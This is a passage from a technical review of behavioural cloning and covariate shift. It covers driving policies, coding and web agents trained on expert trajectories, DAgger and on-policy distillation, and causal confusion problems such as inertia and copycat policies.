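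### The better driver had the worse open-loop score

Bansal and colleagues also tested M0 and M4 open-loop on 10,000 examples of expert driving, measuring the distance between each predicted position and the expert's actual position. M0 had the lower error, even though it drove much worse in the closed-loop tests.

The reversal makes sense given how the models were trained. M0 was trained only to match the expert, and the test measured how well it did that in the same kind of state. M4 was also trained to avoid collisions and return to its lane, which made it somewhat less accurate at copying the expert. Ordinary recordings seldom require either skill, so the test captured the loss in accuracy but missed most of the benefit.

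An open-loop test can still detect poor recovery if it includes states from which the car must recover. On perturbed examples, M0 had a larger error than M1 because it didn't steer back to the original path. The researchers could construct those examples because they already suspected that drift was a problem. It would be harder to construct examples that test for a failure nobody anticipated.

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo later trained models of different sizes on 447,000 hours of driving by safety drivers, about 300 times as much as ChauffeurNet had. As training compute increased, both open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) concludes from this that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. However, these models had the same basic architecture and training objective and differed mainly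 in scale, whereas M0 and M4 had different objectives. Open-loop scores may therefore be useful for comparing sizes of one model but misleading for comparing training methods.

The definition of failure may also have helped the two measures agree. Baniodeh and colleagues counted a scenario as failed if the car caused a collision or travelled a significantly longer or shorter distance than the human driver had, so their closed-loop score partly measured imitation too.

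### From the test track to later systems

After the simulations, Waymo replaced the planning software in a Chrysler Pacifica minivan with M4 and drove the van on a private test track. It followed curves and handled stop signs and turns. Bansal and colleagues did not consider the model fully competitive with existing planning methods. The model could not handle U-turns, its limited view made some junctions difficult, and it sometimes planned turns that were impossible to drive. The planner on Waymo's other vehicles at the time combined machine learning with explicit reasoning.

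The researchers thought the same insights might apply beyond driving, but they also did not claim that they would, noting that other domains could have "different constraints and opportunities". This caution matters for language agents because ChauffeurNet's perturbations and collision loss, like ALVINN's shifted images, relied on geometry that a transcript doesn't have.

Later driving research supports the view that cloning is useful but insufficient alone. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained policies on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco and tested them in simulation on ten-second segments. A segment counted as a failure if the car hit something or left the road. In the hardest 1% of segments, plain cloning failed 9.74% of the time, compared with 3.72% for a policy that combined cloning with reinforcement learning.

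The paper's headline figure, a 38% reduction in failures on the hardest segments, matches a comparison with a stronger imitation method that trains on the results of its own simulated driving, with both methods trained on the hardest tenth of the data. Compared with plain cloning trained on the same data, the reduction was about 55%. However, the combined policy covered only 88% of the distance the human drivers had travelled, compared with 98% for cloning, so some of the safety gain may have come from driving less far. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react to either policy.

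More data has not removed the problem in other recent experiments. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), a cloned policy's closed-loop results approached a plateau after about 20,000 training scenes. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) attributes a cloned policy's failure to respond properly to a braking vehicle ahead to too few training examples of the moments before a stop. A version trained through self-play, in which simulated drivers learn by interacting with one another, collided at an average of 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the cloned version.

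Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says the company now trains its driver with reinforcement learning in simulation. Another model flags poor driving on real roads, and Waymo generates better alternatives for training. A separate system checks each planned path before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls replaying recorded data "insufficient" because the surrounding traffic can't react to the car. Both are company accounts, and neither measures how much each part contributes to safety.

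## Coding agents trained on expert trajectories

Researchers have tested for covariate shift in language agents most directly in software repair. A single repair can take up to 80 turns, so an early mistake can lead to others.

The two main studies, by Lauffer and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, compare plain cloning with training on states the student reached. Both test their agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects, each with tests that the agent can't see.

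### How far student transcripts drift

Lauffer and colleagues measured the drift directly. Their expert was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two students with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters had already learned from it by cloning. The researchers picked ten repair tasks at random and generated 50 attempts with each model. For every turn, they passed the transcript so far through an embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers (here 4,096) so that similar texts get similar lists.

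They then compared student and expert one turn at a time. They took the embeddings for each turn in groups of ten attempts, fitted a Gaussian distribution to each group, and calculated the Fréchet distance between the student and expert groups. In its usual squared form, this is

$$d^2 = \lVert \mu_S - \mu_E \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_S + \Sigma_E - 2(\Sigma_S \Sigma_E)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\mu_S$ and $\mu_E$ are the average embeddings for student and expert, and $\Sigma_S$ and $\Sigma_E$ describe how the attempts vary around those averages. The first term grows when the average transcripts differ, and the second when the attempts vary in different ways.

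The distance between the cloned students and the expert dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept rising after that. The distance between random groups of the expert's own attempts stayed very low, so ordinary variation between attempts can't explain the rise.

This is covariate shift as defined earlier, but it does not show that the students' mistakes caused the drift or that the drift was harmful. A student that solves a task correctly but describes its work in different words also moves away from the expert, and these differences accumulate in the transcript. Attempts that finish early drop out of the comparison, so at later turns the comparison may be between long attempts at different tasks. Training experiments give better evidence of harm because they can show whether training on data from states the student reached improves it.

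### Handing the attempt to the expert

Lauffer and colleagues collected such data with a method they call *on-policy expert corrections*:

1. The student starts a repair and works until a randomly chosen turn between 0 and 30.
2. The program converts the transcript to the expert's format and hands control to the expert, without telling it that another model wrote the earlier turns.
3. The expert continues until it submits a patch or runs out of turns.
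4. The developer keeps the attempt only if the patch passes all the tests and the transcript contains no long repetitions.
5. The student trains on the expert's turns. Its own turns stay in the transcript as context, but a mask excludes them from the loss.

In the attempt with 29 turns of failed search, the bug was in YamlLint, a program that checks configuration files. The student kept rereading the same three source files, mostly 50 lines at a time. Claude read the rest of one file, wrote a short script that reproduced the bug, and then edited and retested the code until it worked.

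Unlike DAgger, this method lets the expert finish the task, so the project's tests can show whether the correction worked. The drawback is that only the expert's first turn follows a transcript written entirely by the student. After that, the history increasingly resembles the expert's own, and DAgger's theoretical guarantee no longer applies.

In the main experiment, the researchers started with a 32-billion-parameter student that had learned from 2,000 of Claude's trajectories, then trained it further on different mixtures of data.

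| Further training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert trajectories | 36.0% |
| 961 expert and 961 corrected trajectories | 39.0% |
| 2,000 expert and 961 corrected trajectories | 40.0% |
| Corrections without the repetition filter | 36.4% |
| Corrections without the mask | 31.8% |

The best mixture had 2,961 trajectories, almost the same number as the purely expert set, so its advantage of 4 percentage points (20 tasks) didn't come from having more data. In a smaller comparison, the agent trained on the even mixture solved 23 more tasks than the one trained on 2,000 expert trajectories. Early experiments also suggested that a mixture worked better than either kind of data alone.

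These gains are modest for a test of 500 tasks, where a score near 40% has a standard error of about 2 points. Differences in the testing set-up can affect scores as much as the corrections do. For example, the larger of the two students in the drift measurement had learned from about 5,000 expert trajectories and no corrections. Its published score was 40.2%, but it solved only 36.4% of the tasks when Lauffer and colleagues tested it.

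Covariate shift also predicts that later handovers should help more, since the student's transcript is further from the expert's by then. The researchers tested this with three training sets of equal size. Handovers in turns 1–6 gave a score of 31.0%, those in turns 7–15 gave 32.4%, and those in turns 16–30 gave 32.6%. The order fits the prediction, but the highest and lowest scores differ by only eight tasks.

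### Why the student's own turns were poor examples

The two failed variants show what can go wrong when a student trains on its own output. Without the mask, the student learned to reproduce both its own turns and the expert's, which removed nearly all of the improvement even though every attempt in the data had ended in a working patch. The repetition filter removed only 3.6% of the trajectories, but leaving them in lowered the model's performance by 3.6 percentage points.

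The smaller student, by contrast, did equally well with and without the mask, solving 17% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the benchmark. Without the filter, it solved 11%, down from 13.3% before this training.

Lauffer and colleagues also trained the students only on their own successful attempts. The smaller student improved little, if at all, and the larger one got much worse.

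The likely reason is that a test result applies to the whole attempt. An agent can solve some easy tasks even after repeating itself without progress for a while, and fine-tuning on such an attempt teaches the repetition along with the solution. The student's turns are still useful as context because they show the expert a situation that needs correcting. ALVINN's shifted images served a similar purpose.

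### Mixing student and expert turns

Li and colleagues stayed closer to the original DAgger. At each turn, they randomly chose whether the student or the expert acted, and they trained the student on the expert's version of the turn either way.

The students had 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the expert had 30 billion. Training ran for five rounds of 512 tasks each. The expert took 100% of the turns in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in each of the last three. Long stretches of uninterrupted student work were therefore rare. Even in the last round, the student had about a 1% chance of taking the next five turns in a row.

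As in the original DAgger, the expert's share keeps the early attempts useful while the student is weak. On-policy distillation has no such help, because the student writes every turn. Training then reduces the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the student's and the expert's token probabilities,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_e) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \log \pi_e(a \mid s)\right]$$

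This quantity is large when the student assigns high probability to text that has low probability under the expert. Unlike DAgger, which needs only the expert's text, the method needs the expert's token probabilities, so it can't use experts that return only text.

Li and colleagues tested all the methods on 466 of the 500 tasks, because the other 34 would not build on their system.

| Training | 4-billion student | 8-billion student |
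|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, expert finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger with mixed turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger did best at both student sizes, but plain cloning accounted for just over 70% of the total gain. Much of what the students learned from cloning may have been how to complete a task in the required form. The smaller student submitted a patch in 52.1% of attempts before training and 97.6% after cloning.

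Training on states the student reached did not guarantee a large improvement either. The smaller student solved about two more tasks with on-policy distillation than with cloning. It solved about seven more than with cloning when the attempt was handed to the expert, much as Lauffer and colleagues had done. With DAgger it solved 20 more, but DAgger also differed from cloning in ways other than the states it covered.

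The two methods used different amounts of data. The cloned student learned from only 684 trajectories, because the researchers kept only the expert's successful repairs. DAgger had up to 2,560 attempts and kept any that ended in a valid submission, whether or not the patch worked, so its data probably included harder tasks. With equal numbers of training samples, DAgger reached 26% on 100 benchmark tasks, while cloning peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%. This makes data quantity a less likely explanation for DAgger's advantage, although equal sample counts do not guarantee equally varied situations.

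Both studies used a language model to label why attempts failed, and these labels are weaker evidence than the success rates. Lauffer and colleagues showed GPT-5 only the last 20 turns of each failed attempt, so it could not identify a mistake made much earlier. Li and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7. After cloning, their smaller student failed to submit a patch on 2.4% of the 466 tasks, or about 11 attempts. One category in their breakdown of these failures accounts for 0.5% of them, which is less than one attempt, so some of the percentages must be based on a different total from the one stated.

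### What divergence from the expert shows

Li and colleagues measured how far the smaller students diverged from the expert by running each one on 100 tasks and averaging the reverse KL divergence over the tokens it produced. With cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training and then rose to about 0.126. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10 after the initial fall. With on-policy distillation, it was still near 0.126 after about 3,000 samples.

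The later rise in divergence under cloning fits covariate shift, since the student trained only on expert transcripts while the researchers measured divergence on the student's own transcripts. But overfitting to 684 trajectories could also cause the rise. Measuring divergence on new expert transcripts would help separate the two explanations, because overfitting should raise it there too.

The averages also don't show whether the gap widens during an attempt. *TCOD* (2026) reports that, for a 3-billion-parameter student trained with on-policy distillation, the divergence rose consistently from turn to turn with either of two experts. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) found a similar trend with a related measure. The expert assigned lower and lower probability to the student's text as the attempt continued, and longer training did not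 solve the problem. These results, which are based on probabilities instead of embeddings, partly replicate the drift that Lauffer and colleagues found.

A wider gap doesn't always mean worse behaviour. *TurnOPD* (2026) compares successful and failed attempts at the same turn. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, the successful attempts often diverged more from the expert, especially in later turns. In a multi-step search task, the failed attempts diverged more. An agent stuck in a loop may be easy for both models to predict, which would keep the divergence low even though the agent is making no progress.

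*PivotOPD* (2026) gives more direct evidence of compounding error because it intervenes during the attempt. It traces failed attempts to an early mistake and reports that correcting that turn often restores success. Guiding the agent for a few turns after the mistake also works. Such errors grow if left uncorrected, but a competent expert can still recover from them, which is the condition for DAgger's linear bound to be useful. Standard on-policy distillation removed most failures in which the agent never finished, but failures that began with an early mistake persisted throughout training.

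One reason may be that the expert is less reliable on the student's transcripts. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) describes a shift on both sides, in which expert transcripts are unfamiliar to the student and the student's transcripts can be unfamiliar to the expert. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) adds that DAgger relies on judging each state on its own, whereas many of an agent's actions can be judged only after later tool results. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) therefore applies the expert's supervision to selected turns and varies how much to trust it.

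### A matched comparison in hardware testing

*LLM4Cov* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of states the student reaches, in a neighbouring field. Its agent writes testbenches, programs that exercise a hardware design in simulation. The simulator measures *coverage*, how much of the design the testbench exercised, and the agent then revises the testbench. The student had 4 billion parameters and the expert 30 billion.

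The researchers compared two training sets of the same size, made with the same number of simulator runs. The expert improved its own weak drafts for the first set and the student's for the second. The student learned more from the second set, even though the expert wrote the improvements in both. This is more direct evidence of covariate shift than the comparison by Li and colleagues, where cloning and DAgger also differed in the amount and selection of data.

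The expert corrections still had a smaller effect than the initial cloning. Cloning the expert's own work raised the pass rate from 28.4% to 60.2%, and a second stage that included expert corrections of student drafts raised it to 67.0%. The second stage also contained other examples, so not all of its gain came from the corrections.

In the final stage, the student trained on its own revisions and reached 69.2%, above the expert's 63.9%. Lauffer and colleagues, in contrast, saw harm when their larger student trained on its own turns. By this stage the student was about as good as the expert, and the simulator had scored each revision separately. The researchers kept only revisions that increased coverage by a set amount, so a useless step couldn't get into the data just because a later one succeeded.

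The hardware agent also has no long transcript in its input, which contains only the design, the latest testbench and the latest simulator output. Its states can differ from the expert's because its drafts are worse, but not because a long record of earlier mistakes has built up.

In robotics, the effect can be large even with the amount of data held fixed. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), a robot trained on 26,373 expert labels succeeded in 66.7% of test scenes. With the same number of labels on states the student had reached, the success rate was 87.8%. Increasing the purely expert data to 111,555 labels raised it to only 78.8%.

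### Web agents

The evidence from web agents is less direct. In *Fine-Tuning Web Agents*, Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues (2024) trained a smaller model on stronger models' successful browsing attempts. According to Zhang and colleagues, Caccia's team identified the mismatch between the expert data and the states the student reaches as a central weakness of this approach and stressed the need to train on those states.

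Many later projects have turned to reinforcement learning to train on those states. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) first trains a student to imitate a 70-billion-parameter expert, then trains it on its own attempts. *WebAgent-R1* (2025) also begins with cloning, and its experiments suggest that this stage is crucial to the reinforcement learning that follows. Other projects still rely on demonstrations, and *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) names OpenWebVoyager and TimeWarp as recent examples.

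An improvement from reinforcement learning can't be attributed to reduced covariate shift alone, because reinforcement learning changes the training signal as well as the states. The student learns which attempts succeeded and may find solutions that the expert never showed. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to keep the expert's labels and change only whether the browsing histories come from the expert or the student, as Zhang and colleagues did with testbench drafts.

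*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) stays closer to the expert's path. It starts from 554 successful trajectories, containing 7,044 state-action pairs, on WebArena, a collection of simulated websites. In each expert state, the student proposes five actions that the expert did not take and learns from what they lead to. This gives the student some experience of leaving the expert's path, but not of states it would reach only after many mistakes.

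### When better cloning removes the advantage

*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that on-policy distillation is faster and more effective than cloning, or training on an expert's text. Xie, Friedman and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) that poorly tuned cloning explains much of this advantage. When they revisited four published comparisons, training the cloned models on successful expert trajectories and choosing learning rates separately for each method, the gap shrank in all four.

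They also ran their own experiments with four student models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. One set of tasks combined ALFWorld, database queries, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Cloning and on-policy distillation reached nearly the same accuracy with careful tuning, but distillation used 23.1 times as many GPU-hours for training on these tasks.

This result is especially relevant to covariate shift because of an intermediate method, in which the student wrote the current turn and the expert scored it, but all earlier turns came from a recorded expert attempt. This method kept the training objective of on-policy distillation but removed the histories that the student's own actions would have produced. It did about as well as full on-policy distillation, so those histories seem to have added little on these tasks.

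Learning rate alone changed the cloned models' validation scores by up to 11.3 percentage points. In experiments by Li and colleagues, DAgger outperformed cloning by 4.4 points for the smaller student and 6.4 for the larger one. Their cloning settings came from an earlier study, so a better-tuned baseline might have narrowed that gap.

The results don't rule out a benefit in software repair. In the main experiments by Xie and colleagues, each expert started as the same model as the student and was then trained with reinforcement learning. Expert and student were therefore more alike than Claude and the students that Lauffer and colleagues trained, so cloning may have left less of a mismatch to correct. None of the tasks involved repairing a large software project, where an early edit can affect dozens of later turns.

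Xie and colleagues tried larger experts. Cloning still recovered most of the expert's improvement on the training tasks, and on-policy distillation recovered less. However, cloning caused a greater loss of ability on other tasks. On-policy training may therefore be worth the extra effort in some cases because it preserves more of the student's existing abilities, a different benefit from correcting covariate shift.

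Developers of large models use different approaches. According to Xie and colleagues, GLM-5, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 used on-policy distillation, while MAI-Thinking-1 and Step 3.5 Flash used supervised fine-tuning on the experts' trajectories.

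## Cars that learned the wrong cause for braking and stopping

DAgger and expert corrections change which states a student learns from, but they don't directly control which part of each state the student uses to choose its action. Some driving policies have relied on a cue that results from the driver's action, or merely accompanies it, and then failed to brake or to start again.

The best-known example, the dashboard brake light described earlier, is a thought experiment, since de Haan and colleagues did not train a car on images with and without the light. It is useful because people know that braking turns on the light, while a network trained on pairs of images and actions can learn only that the two are correlated.

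### How an effect of braking comes to predict it

Suppose a driver brakes for a pedestrian for three seconds, and the car records ten images per second. The brake light is off in the first of the 30 braking images, because the driver is only just pressing the pedal, and on in the other 29. The rule "brake when the light is on" gets those 29 right, and it makes one more mistake when the driver releases the pedal. Two mistakes per stop barely affect the training loss over an hour of driving, but a car that follows this rule never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after the pedal is pressed.

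De Haan and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Let $X^t$ be the student's input at time $t$, which consists of variables such as the pedestrian's position and the state of the brake indicator light. Let $A^t$ be the expert's action, and let $Z^t = [X^{t-1}, A^{t-1}]$ be the previous input and action. Arrows run from $Z^t$ to the variables in $X^t$, because the pedestrian's position depends on where the pedestrian was a moment ago, and the light depends on whether the driver was braking. Arrows also run to $A^t$ from the variables the driver responds to, which include the pedestrian's position but not the light.

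The light and the next action are still correlated in the recordings because both depend on $Z^t$. Braking a moment ago turned the light on, and the pedestrian who caused the braking is usually still there. Statisticians call a variable like $Z^t$ a *confounder* because it makes two things correlate when neither causes the other.

Once the student drives, $A^{t-1}$ is the student's own action. If the student fails to brake for a pedestrian straight ahead, the brake light stays off and no longer indicates what a good driver would do. The pedestrian's presence still indicates this, because a careful driver would brake regardless of who had been driving until then. A policy that relies only on the true causes of the expert's actions therefore still follows a valid rule when the states change.

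In the notation of causal inference, the student needs to learn $p(A^t \mid do(X^t))$, where $do$ means that someone sets the input by hand instead of observing it. Switching the brake light on by hand would not change what the expert does. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a student that correctly predicts the effects of all such interventions must have the correct causal graph. The proof concerns which variables affect the expert's actions, so a student with the right graph could still fail to recognise a pedestrian from an unfamiliar angle, or lack examples of steering back from the edge of the road.

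### Tests with the previous action in view

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five standard control tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to get up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained two sets of networks with the same architecture on the same demonstrations. One set received the expert's previous action, which appeared as a small number on the screen in the Atari games. The other set received the original screen in the Atari games, and random noise in place of the previous action in MountainCar and Hopper.

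All the networks predicted held-out expert actions with almost no error. With enough demonstrations, the networks that couldn't see the previous action approached the expert's score. The networks that could see it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, they had a lower validation loss than the networks that couldn't see it, but earned less reward when they played.

Only one input differed, so the comparison is good evidence that a harmful cue can spoil a cloned policy even when the validation loss looks normal. But the researchers added the cue deliberately, so the tests don't show how often ordinary inputs contain one.

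The recordings alone may not reveal which cue is false. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each variable gave about the expert's action. The two true causes gave 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the false one gave 0.654. A standard test measures how much information each variable adds once the previous state and action are known. All three added less than 0.03 bits, so the test would identify none of them as a cause. It fails because the previous state and action almost completely determine the current state, so the current state adds little new information.

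De Haan and colleagues took a more natural case from the driving results in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). The expert was the navigation system in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, which supplied 2.5 million training frames. The trained networks drove at eight new locations, two on highways and six at urban junctions. If a car was stuck for 30 seconds, the game's driver took over and the researchers counted an intervention.

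In these drives, as described earlier, a network that received the car's past positions drove worse than one that did not, even though it predicted the expert better. Its average distance was 144.92, against 268.95 for the network without history. Wang and colleagues describe their perplexity as a negative log-likelihood, which fits the reported values of 0.834 with history and 0.989 without, since perplexity in the usual sense can't be below 1. If they used natural logarithms, the network with history typically gave the expert's action a probability of about 43%, and the other about 37%, so the gain in prediction was modest.

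Wang and colleagues included some recoveries in the training data by disturbing the expert's controls every 30 seconds, then removing the disturbed actions so that the network would learn only the corrections. The network still drove worse when it was given past positions. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic driving, though nobody changed the recorded positions during a drive to test whether the network relied on them. The network's own past positions may also have differed from the expert's, which could have caused errors even if it had learned to use them sensibly.

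### Trying out possible causes

De Haan and colleagues propose to find the true causes by experiment. Each of the $n$ input variables may or may not be a cause, so there are $2^n$ possible graphs. They train one network on randomly masked inputs instead of a separate policy for each graph. The network receives $[X \odot G,\, G]$, where $G$ is a list of ones and zeros that keeps some variables and sets the rest to zero. Changing $G$ after training gives a policy that relies on a different set of variables.

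The researchers can choose among these policies by running them in the environment and recording the total reward for each mask, or by collecting states in which the policies disagree most and asking the expert what it would do there. Either way, a linear model estimates how much each variable helps, so they don't have to try every mask.

In MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies for only tens of episodes brought rewards close to those of networks trained without the added cue. The chosen masks kept the true causes and left out the previous action. Asking the expert also helped and required far fewer labels than DAgger, which needed hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper.

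The Atari games were harder because a screen isn't already divided into separate causes. Another network first had to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, which somewhat reduced performance. Even with 30 numbers, there are more than a billion possible masks. Running the policies worked well in Pong and UpNDown, where it matched the performance of a network that used the same compression without the added cue. Expert queries were ineffective in these games. Random masking alone, the idea behind ChauffeurNet's past-motion dropout, improved performance only in UpNDown.

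Separating the inputs into distinct variables matters a good deal. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the MountainCar inputs so that each number mixed true causes with the false one, the reward with expert queries fell from −140 to −165. They tested their remedy only in these simple settings. A real car adds a safety problem, because it is unacceptable to find out that pedestrians matter by running a policy that ignores them.

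### Cars that stopped and did not start again

Even without a history of observations, a policy can infer its previous action from the car's current speed. Codevilla and colleagues trained driving policies that received one image at a time, along with the current speed. In the recordings, a stationary car almost always stays still at the next moment, so low speed predicts no throttle. A policy that learns this correlation may stop at a red light and stay there after it turns green.

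Codevilla and colleagues call this the *inertia problem*. They counted a failed drive as an example if the car stayed still, with no attempt to use the throttle, for at least 8 seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with more training data. Extra hours of ordinary driving add restarts, but they add many more moments of waiting, and the correlation between standing still and not accelerating stays just as strong.

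The researchers kept speed as an input because a single image doesn't show whether the car has to accelerate or brake to reach the right speed. They also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image. Both tasks share the layers that process the image, so those layers have to represent visible signs of how fast a car would be going, such as a clear road or a traffic light. The policy can then depend less on the speed input.

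The table gives the percentage of drives completed on the NoCrash benchmark, averaged over three runs.

| Traffic | Training town, without speed prediction | Training town, with it | New town and weather, without it | New town and weather, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 97 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 72 | 83 | 54 | 56 |
| Dense | 28 | 42 | 13 | 24 |

Speed prediction helped most on empty roads in the new town and hardly at all in regular traffic there. In dense traffic it nearly doubled the success rate, from 13 ± 4% to 24 ± 8%, but the results varied widely between runs. The table counts all kinds of failure together, so it doesn't show how many of the extra successes came from cars that restarted properly. Codevilla and colleagues still saw the inertia problem after adding speed prediction.

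The 8-second rule detects that a car is staying still but doesn't show why. A car that fails to detect the green light will also stay still, whatever it has learned about speed. A more direct test of whether the speed input is the cause would be to feed a stationary car a false speed and see whether it drives off.

Chance also affects which habit a network learns. Codevilla and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their random seed. One ran into the vehicle ahead more often, while the other stopped often, even when nothing threatened it, and ran out of time more often. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) explains that a remedy for inertia should be judged on both how often the car gets stuck and how often it crashes, because a car that applies more throttle gets stuck less but hits more cars.

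Samsami and colleagues compress an overhead view into 128 numbers and test which of them are *Granger causes* of the car's speed, meaning that their past values help predict its future speed. Only two passed the test. A small network sets the speed from those two numbers, and a separate imitation model chooses the path. They report that, in the CARLA simulator, this method reduced inertia failures by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30% compared with earlier methods.

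This selection needs only recordings, so it is far cheaper than trying out masks on the road, but it can more easily pick out the wrong causes. The test finds true causes only if the data include everything that influences the speed. A dashboard brake light, which was not in the overhead view, might well pass the test because it comes on before the car slows down.

### The copycat problem

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that in many reported cases of causal confusion, the policy mistakes the expert's previous action for the cause of the next one. If a driver waits at a red light for 20 seconds and then drives for 20 seconds, making ten decisions per second, a policy that repeats the driver's last action is wrong in only one of the 400 decisions, when the light turns green. But if the policy controls the car,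 it repeats its own decision to wait and never leaves the light.

They expect the problem when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the student can easily infer the previous action from its input. Driving meets both conditions. A language agent can read its previous command in the transcript, but successive commands often differ. For example, an agent may search, then open a file, then edit it. By analogy, the risk should be greatest in stretches of similar commands.

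Wen and colleagues tested cloning on six simulated robot tasks. They hid the robots' velocities, so a policy needed two successive observations to know how fast its joints were moving. To check whether policies were copying their earlier actions, they trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. The cloned policies' actions were easier to predict than the expert's in all six tasks. In Hopper, the network's mean squared error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. The clones tended to earn less reward relative to the expert on tasks where this gap was larger. One walking robot kept its right knee extended until it fell over, and some running robots never moved from their starting position.

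High predictability alone doesn't prove copying, because smoothing out small variations in the expert's behaviour may also make a clone predictable. The remedy is a better test because it removes information about the previous action and leaves the demonstrations unchanged.

Dropping the earlier observation would remove that information too, but it would also remove the velocities. In five of the six tasks, cloning with two observations did better than cloning with one, despite the copying. Wen and colleagues therefore split the policy into an encoder $E$, which turns the observations into features $e_t$, and a decoder $F$, which maps the features to an action. A third network, the adversary $D$, is trained to predict the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the features, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction difficult.

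Hiding everything about the previous action would go too far. If the right action at both moments is to brake, features that reveal nothing about the first can't say much about the second. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action, $a_t$. The encoder gains nothing by hiding what $a_t$ already gives away, so it has a reason to remove only the surplus information about $a_{t-1}$. The full objective is

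$$\min_{E,F}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(e_t),a_t)\big] + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_E(e_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(D(\mu_{e_t},a_t),\,a_{t-1}\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary imitation error. The second limits how much information of any kind the features carry by keeping their distribution $p_E$ close to a standard normal distribution. The third subtracts the adversary's error, so larger errors in the adversary's predictions from the average features $\mu_{e_t}$ lower the encoder's loss. The constants $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ weight the two penalties.

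The results below are average rewards. DAgger had 1,000 expert labels, except in Humanoid, where it had 500,000.

| Task | Cloning with history | With the adversarial method | DAgger | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| Reacher | −64 | −54 | −15 | −10 |
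| Humanoid | 565 | 671 | 812 | 4,963 |

The adversarial method outperformed plain cloning in every task, using only the original recordings. DAgger did even better, by a wide margin in Walker2d and Reacher. Dropout on the earlier observation did worse than plain cloning in five of the six tasks. Wen and colleagues suggest that dropout is suited to a false cue in a single input, whereas here the cue was spread over many inputs.

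A further measurement in Hopper supports their explanation. When the policy was trained with the adversary but without the general limit on information, its features contained no more information about the previous action than the next action does. Plain cloning had looked accurate on test data because it copied the previous action. This policy's error in predicting the expert on the same data was more than ten times as large, yet its reward rose from 293 to 683.

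The method has not been shown to solve causal confusion for camera images, which most cars rely on. Wen and colleagues report that their improvement in image-based experiments was not significant, and they leave the problem open in that setting.

### Eye-tracking and hidden influences

*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses the expert's gaze to supply the missing information. Human drivers tend to look at whatever affects their decisions, and an eye-tracker can record this, so they don't have to provide extra labels. The method turns the recorded gaze into a heat map for each image, then adds a penalty to the cloning loss when the network's visual activity is strong where the person didn't look or weak where the person did. The car doesn't need an eye-tracker after training.

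In CARLA, Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded 71 minutes of driving on ten tasks chosen for their potential to cause confusion. The gaze penalty improved the driving score over plain cloning by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% on new ones. These are useful gains from little data, but the choice of tasks probably favours the method.

Their Atari experiments show more clearly that the penalty acts on false cues. Across 15 games, the penalty raised scores by an average of 13.0% on normal screens and by 27.1% when the screen also displayed the previous action. It did not always restore the full score. In Demon Attack, displaying the previous action cut the cloned player's score from 734 to 263, and the penalty brought it back to 437.

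A network can learn from gaze data to ignore a brake light on the dashboard. It can't learn to ignore a cue spread over time this way, because the parts of earlier images that deserve attention may also reveal what the car was doing. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method is not designed for the copycat problem.

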